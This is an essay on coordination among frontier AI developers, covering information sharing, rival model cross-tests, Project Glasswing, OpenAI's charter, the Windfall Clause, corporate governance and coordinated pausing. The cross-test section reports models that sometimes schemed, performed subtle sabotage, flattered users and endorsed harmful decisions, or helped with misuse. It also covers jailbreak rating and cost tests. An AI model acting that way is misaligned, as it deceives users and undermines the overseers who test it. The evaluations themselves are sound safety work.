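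The Forum's publications are easier to assess. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, mostly on how to test models, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protect models from attack. In November it added a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how the scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. Without a common scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently, or fix a minor one while a serious one stays open. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum is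 taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google, on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could require more of companies than the Forum does if it can punish members that ignore its standards.

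### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. The tests used deliberately difficult scenarios to measure what the models were inclined to do under pressure, so the results are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

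OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3, its own strongest performer, at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

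Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, though OpenAI's other three models often looked more worrying than either Claude model. Those three were more willing to help with misuse, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs among the results. Models from both companies sometimes flattered simulated users and endorsed their harmful decisions. The Claude models were better at subtle sabotage in a test designed to measure it.

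These results are not a reliable ranking of the models. In one of OpenAI's tests, for instance, human testers had developed the conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular models. OpenAI then replayed those conversations to other models, including Claude, so the test may have missed weaknesses in Claude. The exchange was more useful for finding gaps in each company's testing. Some of Anthropic's tests covered behaviour, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI had not made a priority. Anthropic argued that there are too many possible scenarios for any research team to explore alone.

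The tests covered only models that were already on sale, so they could not have delayed a release. OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, before the results came out. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, said that this kind of collaboration was becoming more important, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But the two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked access it had given OpenAI because of a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic did this research on its own, with no matching tests from the other developers.

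### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company decided not to release the model generally. It instead gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon (through its cloud business), which all compete with Anthropic in AI.

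Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share information and good practice as far as they could. One early discovery was a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

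Flaws still have to be patched after they are found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agreed that patching had become the bottleneck and said many partners were using the model to write patches too.

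Glasswing is much more one-sided than the 2025 tests. Anthropic decides who gets access and on what terms. Partners do not have to open their own models in return, but they pay for what they use after their free credits run out. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the members into one tier of a broader programme to which security professionals can apply. Glasswing therefore looks more like a supplier giving selected customers early access than a pact between rivals, although people who never use Claude also benefit when a partner fixes widely used software.

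### Why sharing is easier than slowing down

Many companies can use the same safety finding at once. If one developer discovers a jailbreak and tells five others, all six can defend against it, and the first developer's defence works as well as before. Market share is different because one company's gain is usually another's loss.

Sharing still has a cost. Suppose that preparing a finding for a rival, including legal review, costs a company 2 points. The finding is worth 3 to the rival. It also brings 1 point back to the company that shared it, because a scandal involving any chatbot would damage confidence in all of them. If two companies each have one finding to share, the payoffs are:

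| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Sharing safety findings is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one. A company that withholds its finding saves a little work but does not capture the market, as a company that rushes out a model might. Its rival can therefore recover from being let down once and then stop sharing. If the group excludes members that contribute nothing, a company that withholds gets a payoff of 3 once and then 0, while one that shares gets 2 every round, so sharing has the higher total by the second round.

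The dilemma disappears if harm from one company's model would also hurt its rivals badly enough. Suppose a terrorist attack planned with one company's model would bring harsh new rules for all of them, so that a company that shares safety information gains 3 points instead of 1 from helping its rival prevent the attack. Sharing then leaves the company better off, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the finding would also help the rival build a better product, so that a company loses 5 points by sharing it instead of 2. If the benefits stay the same, each company would get −1 if both shared and 0 if neither did, so both would prefer that neither shared. This helps explain why the Forum handles information about jailbreaks and threats and restricts how members can use it. Companies would be much less willing to share a new training method that makes a model both safer and more useful.

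Companies also have a reason to share information when something threatens their business. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers that copy their models by training on the models' outputs, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg. This sharing helps all three companies and hurts competitors outside the group.

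### What companies may keep to themselves

The threat of exclusion works only if the other members notice that a company is holding back. They can see whether it contributes anything, but not what it leaves out. A member could regularly report minor jailbreaks and keep quiet about a serious failure in an unreleased model, where a warning would matter most. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that companies share less when they fear penalties from regulators, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. Antitrust law also discourages sharing because it limits what competitors may tell each other. A proposed US law would protect the sharing of threat information.

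The Forum recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from any duty to report incidents to the government, so that a company does not trigger the duty by warning its peers. This would probably encourage companies to be more candid. It would also let developers discuss a near miss among themselves without the public or a regulator finding out.

Sharing can also encourage free-riding. If every company expects to receive the others' findings, each has less reason to pay for its own research, and the group may share efficiently but discover too little. A company that receives a finding also doesn't have to act on it. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini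 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI then drew up a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already used. Google, which makes Gemini, helped found the Forum, so membership was evidently not enough to bring its safeguards up to the level of the best. It is unclear from the results whether Google lacked the knowledge or chose not to pay for the defences.

Some safety information also reveals where companies stand in the race. A company that warns its rivals that its next model can help design a biological weapon also tells them roughly how capable that model is. In the 2013 racing model, teams that learned they were close to each other took more risks. The Forum's sharing of "capabilities of concern" could encourage risk-taking in the same way, whereas a report of a jailbreak in a model already on the market reveals much less about a company's progress.

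### Effects on the speed of the race

Shared findings can make AI safer at whatever speed companies choose, but they may also affect that choice, depending on who benefits most. In the assurance game at the start, a company needed to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival would be careful before it would choose to be careful itself. If shared findings improve every kind of release by the same amount, that threshold does not change. But a careful company would have found many of the flaws through its own testing, so the findings may be worth more to a company that tested less. If they add half a point to each payoff for being fast and nothing to the payoffs for being careful, rushing becomes more tempting and the threshold rises from two-thirds to five-sixths.

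In Fudenberg and Koh's model of gradual progress, faster safety research made firms more willing to pace themselves, which is a reason for more optimism. But in Gan's model, labs offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by speeding up. Sharing so far has consisted mainly of defences against specific attacks, and seems too modest to have much of either effect. A developer that receives a list of jailbreaks still loses customers if it spends an extra three months on its next model.

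Glasswing did not remove that pressure either. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. The project gave defenders a head start, but its length depended on how fast Anthropic's competitors moved.

Testing each other's models has more potential to change behaviour than sharing safety information, because it can give companies in an assurance game the evidence they need about a rival. The tests would have to be regular and take place before release, when a company can still decide to wait. They would also expose unreleased models to a competitor, which is one reason to use outside assessors instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect test results would not be enough, because each company would still do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

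## Promises made in advance: OpenAI's charter, the Windfall Clause and duties to shareholders

A company can try to escape a prisoner's dilemma by promising, years ahead, how it will behave if it falls behind or how it will share the gains if it wins. Such promises are easiest to make early on, before anyone knows who will lead, but companies become tempted to break them once they know.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

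In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

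The 2013 racing model shows why a company might make this promise even if it expected to lose the race. In a close race, both companies would be better off if the follower dropped out and let the leader take every precaution. But once the leader takes those precautions, the follower could do even better by cutting its own and overtaking. A leader that foresees this will not take every precaution unless a penalty or a contract backs the promise. OpenAI's charter is a public statement of principles, and no other company is a party to it, so a rival that expected OpenAI's help probably could not enforce the promise.

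To invoke the promise, OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was ahead, that it had the right values and took safety seriously, and that it would probably succeed within two years. The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide all of this itself. The two companies would then have to agree on what assistance meant, which could range from lending researchers and computing power to not training a competing model. The rival might not want a competitor's staff near its secrets, and an agreement by one of two leading companies to stop competing raises an antitrust question.

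The promise is hardest to apply in a close race, which is also where the 2013 model predicts the most danger. Suppose OpenAI puts its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60% and a rival's at 65%. Both chances are high enough to trigger the promise, but nobody can estimate them accurately enough to tell which company is ahead. If the rival had made the same promise, each company could reasonably wait for the other to step aside. The requirement that the rival be safety-conscious is more useful, because it gives a leader that wants OpenAI's help a reason to be careful.

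OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as part of a wider effort to weaken the company's incentive to race. It listed the promise alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to stop OpenAI from chasing unlimited profit at the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. It also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement at that time (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

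It is unclear whether the promise still stands, and a rival would be unwise to count on it. OpenAI left it out of a new set of principles in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that the company would no longer step aside. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to extremes, and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. That is hard to reconcile with the charter, under which OpenAI would help a single leading project to finish first. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise in it, and the company does not appear to have formally withdrawn it.

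### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a company commit, before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to giving away a rising share of them. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, for example by retraining people who lose their jobs to automation.

The proposed schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The bands are percentages of world output, so inflation and ordinary economic growth do not trigger the clause. The last column below shows what a company would owe if its annual profit equalled 2% of world output.

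| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Share given away within the band | Owed by a company earning 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% × 0.01 = 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% × 0.2 = 0.2% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0 |

The company would owe 0.209% of world output, or 10.45% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues use a projected world output of $268 trillion for 2060, in 2010 dollars. On that projection, the company would earn $5.36 trillion, give away about $560 billion and keep $4.8 trillion.

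Signing the Windfall Clause early makes it affordable. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After adjusting for the low probability and the delay, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

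### How far sharing the prize weakens the race

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality, and said little about racing. But a company that must share its winnings gains less from coming first, and the RAND model of two competing countries can give a rough idea of how much smaller that gain would need to be to change the game. In the earlier example, the prizes were 10 and 2. A country that accelerated alone gained a quarter of the gap between the prizes, or 2 points, but lost 1 point by accelerating. The gap would have to fall from 8 to below 4 to turn that prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

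Suppose both parties are companies that have signed the clause, and their profits are proportional to the prizes, so the loser earns a fifth as much as the winner.

| Winner's profit, as a share of world output | Share the winner gives away | Gap between the prizes | Gain from accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no clause) | 0% | 8 | 2 |
| 2% | 10.5% | 7.0 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 6.4 | 1.60 |
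| 50% | 43.6% | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The clause would remove the dilemma only if the winner earned at least half of everything the world produces. At more plausible levels of profit, it reduces the reward for speed only slightly, because it is designed so that a signatory always has a reason to earn more. That design makes companies less likely to dodge the clause. Steeper rates would slow the race more, but it would be harder to persuade companies to sign.

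Paying the runner-up would work better than paying outsiders, because it raises the second prize as well as lowering the first. If the winner handed over a fifth of its prize, the prizes would be 8 and 4, and the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 1. But companies that share profits this way have less reason to compete on price, so antitrust law might forbid the arrangement.

### Where the clause fails

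The clause would not affect today's race. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $100 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Signing early would matter only if companies already race for profits they hope to make decades from now, and even then they would discount the donations as heavily as the profits.

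A company could also reduce its donation by keeping its profits low. If the company earning 2% of world output spent half of that profit on renting more computing power, its donation would fall from $560 billion to $24 billion. In effect, every extra dollar of computing power would cost it only 80 cents. A clause meant to share profits could therefore encourage the leader to spend more on its next model. Basing the donation on revenue would remove this incentive, but it would burden companies with thin margins the most.

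Enforcement is another weakness. A company could move its AI business to a subsidiary or a country that the contract did not cover. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about loopholes, strategic accounting and outright evasion. They thought careful drafting could prevent some of this, but could not stop a company determined to break the contract. A company earning 2% of world output would have an income comparable to a large country's, and a court might struggle to make it pay.

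Rivals that do not sign a windfall clause keep all their windfall profits, so they have the same reason to race as before and more money to reinvest than a signatory with the same profits. A tax would avoid this problem within any country that imposed it. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but argued that the clause needs only willing companies, not a political majority, and that it could help people in countries where the company pays no tax. No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause.

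### What directors owe shareholders

American corporate law gives directors some room to give away a windfall or hold back a profitable model, though people often assume it obliges companies to put profit first. Directors must act in the company's best interests, but under the business judgment rule, courts largely defer to their view of what those interests are. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, the benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, and courts have upheld charitable donations on the theory that they help the donor.

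Courts also judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Windfall Clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but the grant was reasonable because nobody could count on that outcome at the time.

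By the same logic, a board that delayed a model to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation would face little legal risk from shareholders. Its legal position would be weaker if it admitted that the delay would permanently damage the company and benefit only outsiders. Giving up a race to help a competitor win, as OpenAI promised in its charter, comes close to this second case.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced this legal risk by becoming public benefit corporations. This form allows directors to pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects, as well as shareholders' financial interests, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

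Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance these interests, but they need not put safety first. A board that released a model quickly could argue that it needed the revenue to pursue its mission, and a court would probably defer to that judgment too. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance. The people most likely to suffer from a rushed release have no say in it unless they own shares.

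### Who can replace the directors

Directors have more reason to worry about losing their seats than about losing a lawsuit. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect and remove them, and the company often pays them partly in shares, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share sale that November. Investors who want faster releases therefore cannot vote the leadership out.

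The arrangement does not guarantee caution either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run the company as long as enough of them stayed, and that together with the employees they could overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Before Anthropic's share sale, a supermajority of investors could also end the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Power has since shifted towards the founders, so the company's willingness to give up profit for safety depends heavily on what they want.

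OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions with state attorneys general. But one observer told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change that agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. If he is right, the need to attract investors could weaken the safeguard meant to protect the company's mission from them.

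### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance shareholders' interests against its mission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also warned inside the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in the prospectus of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. One risk was that Anthropic's models might improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

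These disclosures offer some legal protection. A shareholder who sued over a costly delay would have bought the shares after receiving a warning that the company had other aims. But disclosing a danger does not commit a company to doing anything about it, and companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the October filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he read it, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) even if other companies did not, but would adopt its other pacing proposals only if the whole industry did. He also thought the business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its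 rivals if it did not achieve this.

### Money pushes harder than the law

The law, then, gives directors considerable room to slow down, especially at a public benefit corporation whose founders control the votes, but the need for money limits that room. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion. A company with commitments this large needs its sales to keep growing, and a long delay could threaten that growth. Rijo also reported that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts.

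If a short delay of three months cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for that period, however, the company would lose about $1.7 billion, which it could easily afford. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and it raised a further $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The larger risk is that customers who leave during the delay do not come back.

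Investors with few votes can still put pressure on a company by selling their shares or refusing to buy new ones. Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value it less highly. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing power and reduces the wealth of employees who hold shares. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), so the value of most of their holdings still depended on the price after that day. Employees who believe a delay is right can therefore still stand to lose a lot of money from it. Nobody has measured how strongly this affects decisions at AI companies, and some of their staff have publicly favoured slowing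 down.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

As a company grows, its earlier promises become more expensive to keep. In September 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer contained that promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account. The new version instead set safety goals that Anthropic would publish and grade itself against.

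OpenAI has kept its main safety rules but left itself a way to relax them. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It set four conditions for doing so:

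- it must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

In 2026, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism when it first appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

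There is a reasonable case for such a clause. A company that can relax its rules if a rival undercuts it loses less by being careful first, so in an assurance game it needs less confidence that its rival will be careful too. The clause may also discourage rivals from cutting corners, since they would expect OpenAI to respond and would keep their advantage only briefly. A company without such a clause may abandon its rules under pressure anyway, without meeting any conditions or telling anyone.

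But the clause can also lead careful companies to lower their standards when a careless one does. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and two other companies all score 8. If one of the others drops to 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. If that company then drops to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. Companies that all have this clause would not start the decline, because each can relax its safeguards only if a rival is less careful. But once one company starts it, the rest can lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

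The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose the chance of a serious attack using AI is 1% a year when every company has strong safeguards, and 10% when one company does not, because attackers will use whichever model lets them. If a second company relaxes its safeguards too, the chance might rise only to 11%, and that company could argue that it had made little difference. Three more could follow with the same argument. Restoring safeguards at any one of these companies would then barely reduce the risk, so none would have much reason to go first. The argument fails for dangers that each model adds separately, such as a model acting harmfully without being asked to, because a rival's uncontrolled AI system does not make OpenAI's any safer.

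OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Two competing models failed the FAR.AI jailbreak tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood. If those models counted as high-risk, OpenAI could have claimed that the situation described in its clause had already arisen. It would still have had to show that the clause's other conditions were met, but the clause does not require it to convince anyone outside the company.

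## A scheme for pausing together when a model fails a test

OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its safeguards after a careless rival has relaxed its own. Companies could also commit to match each other's caution, so that each stops dangerous work when the others do.

### Why nobody stopped in 2023

The best-known call for every developer to stop at once is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people signed it. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the main developers. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

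No developer paused. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reported that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Within days of the letter, interviewers had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. He saw no effective way to pause without governments.

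The letter's organisers thought the labs wanted a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve that pressure. This would be right in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to pause if the others do, but the letter gave the labs no evidence that their rivals would stop. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) also blames the letter's failure on the labs' lack of confidence in each other.

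The terms were also uneven, because a limit set at GPT-4 would have held OpenAI in place while its rivals caught up. And the pause would have started and ended on set dates, regardless of what anyone had learned about the models. Max Tegmark, who helped lead the effort, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one.

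The institute's precedent came from the 1970s, when scientists halted some genetic experiments. The halt led to the safety rules of the 1975 Asilomar conference. This is encouraging, but most of the scientists were academics, who had no customers to lose.

### The five steps

Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different kind of pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. A failed safety test would start it, and better safeguards would end it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the five steps:

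1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
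5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The developers would repeat this each time a model failed, and could carry on with unrelated work. The third step matters most because rivals with similar models will probably reach the same capability soon, so stopping only the first developer would achieve little. If the rivals stop too, the first developer also loses less by being honest about its results.

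### One failed test under four versions

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges companies to stop. Suppose company A's new model fails a biological-weapons test because it would give an amateur too much help. Companies B and C are training similar models that would fail too. Adding safeguards takes three months. With illustrative numbers:

- pausing for three months costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales
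- each company that carries on takes $1 billion of business from each company that pauses
- each model released without safeguards costs each of the three companies $1.5 billion on average, through lawsuits, new restrictions and lost public trust

The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| Who carries on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only B | −3.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| B and C | −6 | −2 | −2 |
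| All three | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each company is $1.5 billion better off carrying on, whatever the others do, but each is $3.5 billion worse off if all three carry on than if all three pause.

Under voluntary pausing, the companies make no promises, and only public pressure pushes them to stop. B and C learn about the failure only if A tells them. If A pauses and they don't, A loses $6 billion, compared with $4.5 billion if it carries on too. Public pressure would have to cost a company more than $1.5 billion to change its decision, and the public rarely knows what a company is training. Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because the companies have no agreement with each other.

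In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that voluntary pausing is fragile. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought such one-sided promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards at that point. It also committed to matching any competitor's safeguards that were more effective and cost about the same. In June 2026 it said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did too.

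The second version is a contract among the three companies. Each must hire a third party to test its models, and must tell the others about any failure and pause when one occurs. If A's model fails, B and C therefore learn roughly how capable it is. If the contract sets damages of $2 billion, B has reason to comply only if it thinks the chance of being caught and made to pay is above 75%. This version carries the most antitrust risk, because competitors agree directly to hold back their products.

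In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all its frontier models. If A's model fails, the auditor tells A to pause for that reason, and tells B and C to pause because another developer's model failed. The auditor doesn't have to reveal whose model failed or how it works, although B and C could probably guess whose it was. Because the auditor also tests B's models, B may find it harder to hide forbidden work. If the chance of catching B rose from 50% to 80% and the damages stayed the same, B's expected gain of $0.5 billion from defecting would become an expected loss of $0.1 billion. B could still train a model in secret or give the auditor a weaker one. Felstead considers this version easier to defend in court than a direct agreement, but not safe.

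The fourth version is a law that requires companies to test their models and to pause if one fails. It also binds companies that would never sign a contract, and obeying it does not violate antitrust law. A regulator could forbid B from selling any model trained during the pause, which would remove most of B's reason to cheat. But if B were in a country without the law, it could keep training and gain $0.5 billion while A and C lost $3.5 billion each. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that the United States was about to pass such a law.

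### Choosing the trigger

A company that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to dispute what the result means, so the companies need to agree on that beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A biological-weapons test is harder to read than a price, because someone has to judge how much the model helped and how much help is too much.

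Disagreement about the danger point can prevent cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players could avert a disaster if they contributed enough money together. Cooperation collapsed when the players were unsure how much was enough, even if they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. A simple trigger that everyone accepts may therefore work better than a more accurate one that companies can dispute. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a trigger. This is simple, but it shows only roughly what a model can do.

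False alarms are a bigger problem in a joint scheme than for a single company. Suppose each of three developers tests four safe models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger. A developer that paused only for its own failures would have a 19% chance each year of at least one needless pause. If every failure stops all three, the chance is 46%. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a scheme's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. Requiring a second test before rivals have to stop would reduce false alarms but add some delay.

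A trigger can also come too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of gradual progress, a pause stops new risk from building up, but the capabilities that firms already have remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up. Two equally advanced firms in the model would pause if they were only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, but would keep racing if they were too far ahead. In 2024 Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, criticised companies for experimenting until the danger was obvious and only then considering a pause. A test cannot find a dangerous capability before some model has it, so the companies would need to set the pass mark well below the level at which a model could do serious harm.

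### Deciding which work is similar

After A's model fails, B may argue that its own model is not "similar" because it is smaller or uses different training data. A narrow definition of "similar" would let B avoid the pause by making small changes. A broad definition might stop almost all frontier training because one model failed a test related to biology, which would make companies reluctant to join.

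A shared auditor could prevent some of this argument by giving B's and C's unfinished models the test that A's model failed. But a model that passes halfway through training may fail a month later, so the auditor would have to repeat the test at fixed intervals. B and C would also have to give the auditor access to their most secret work.

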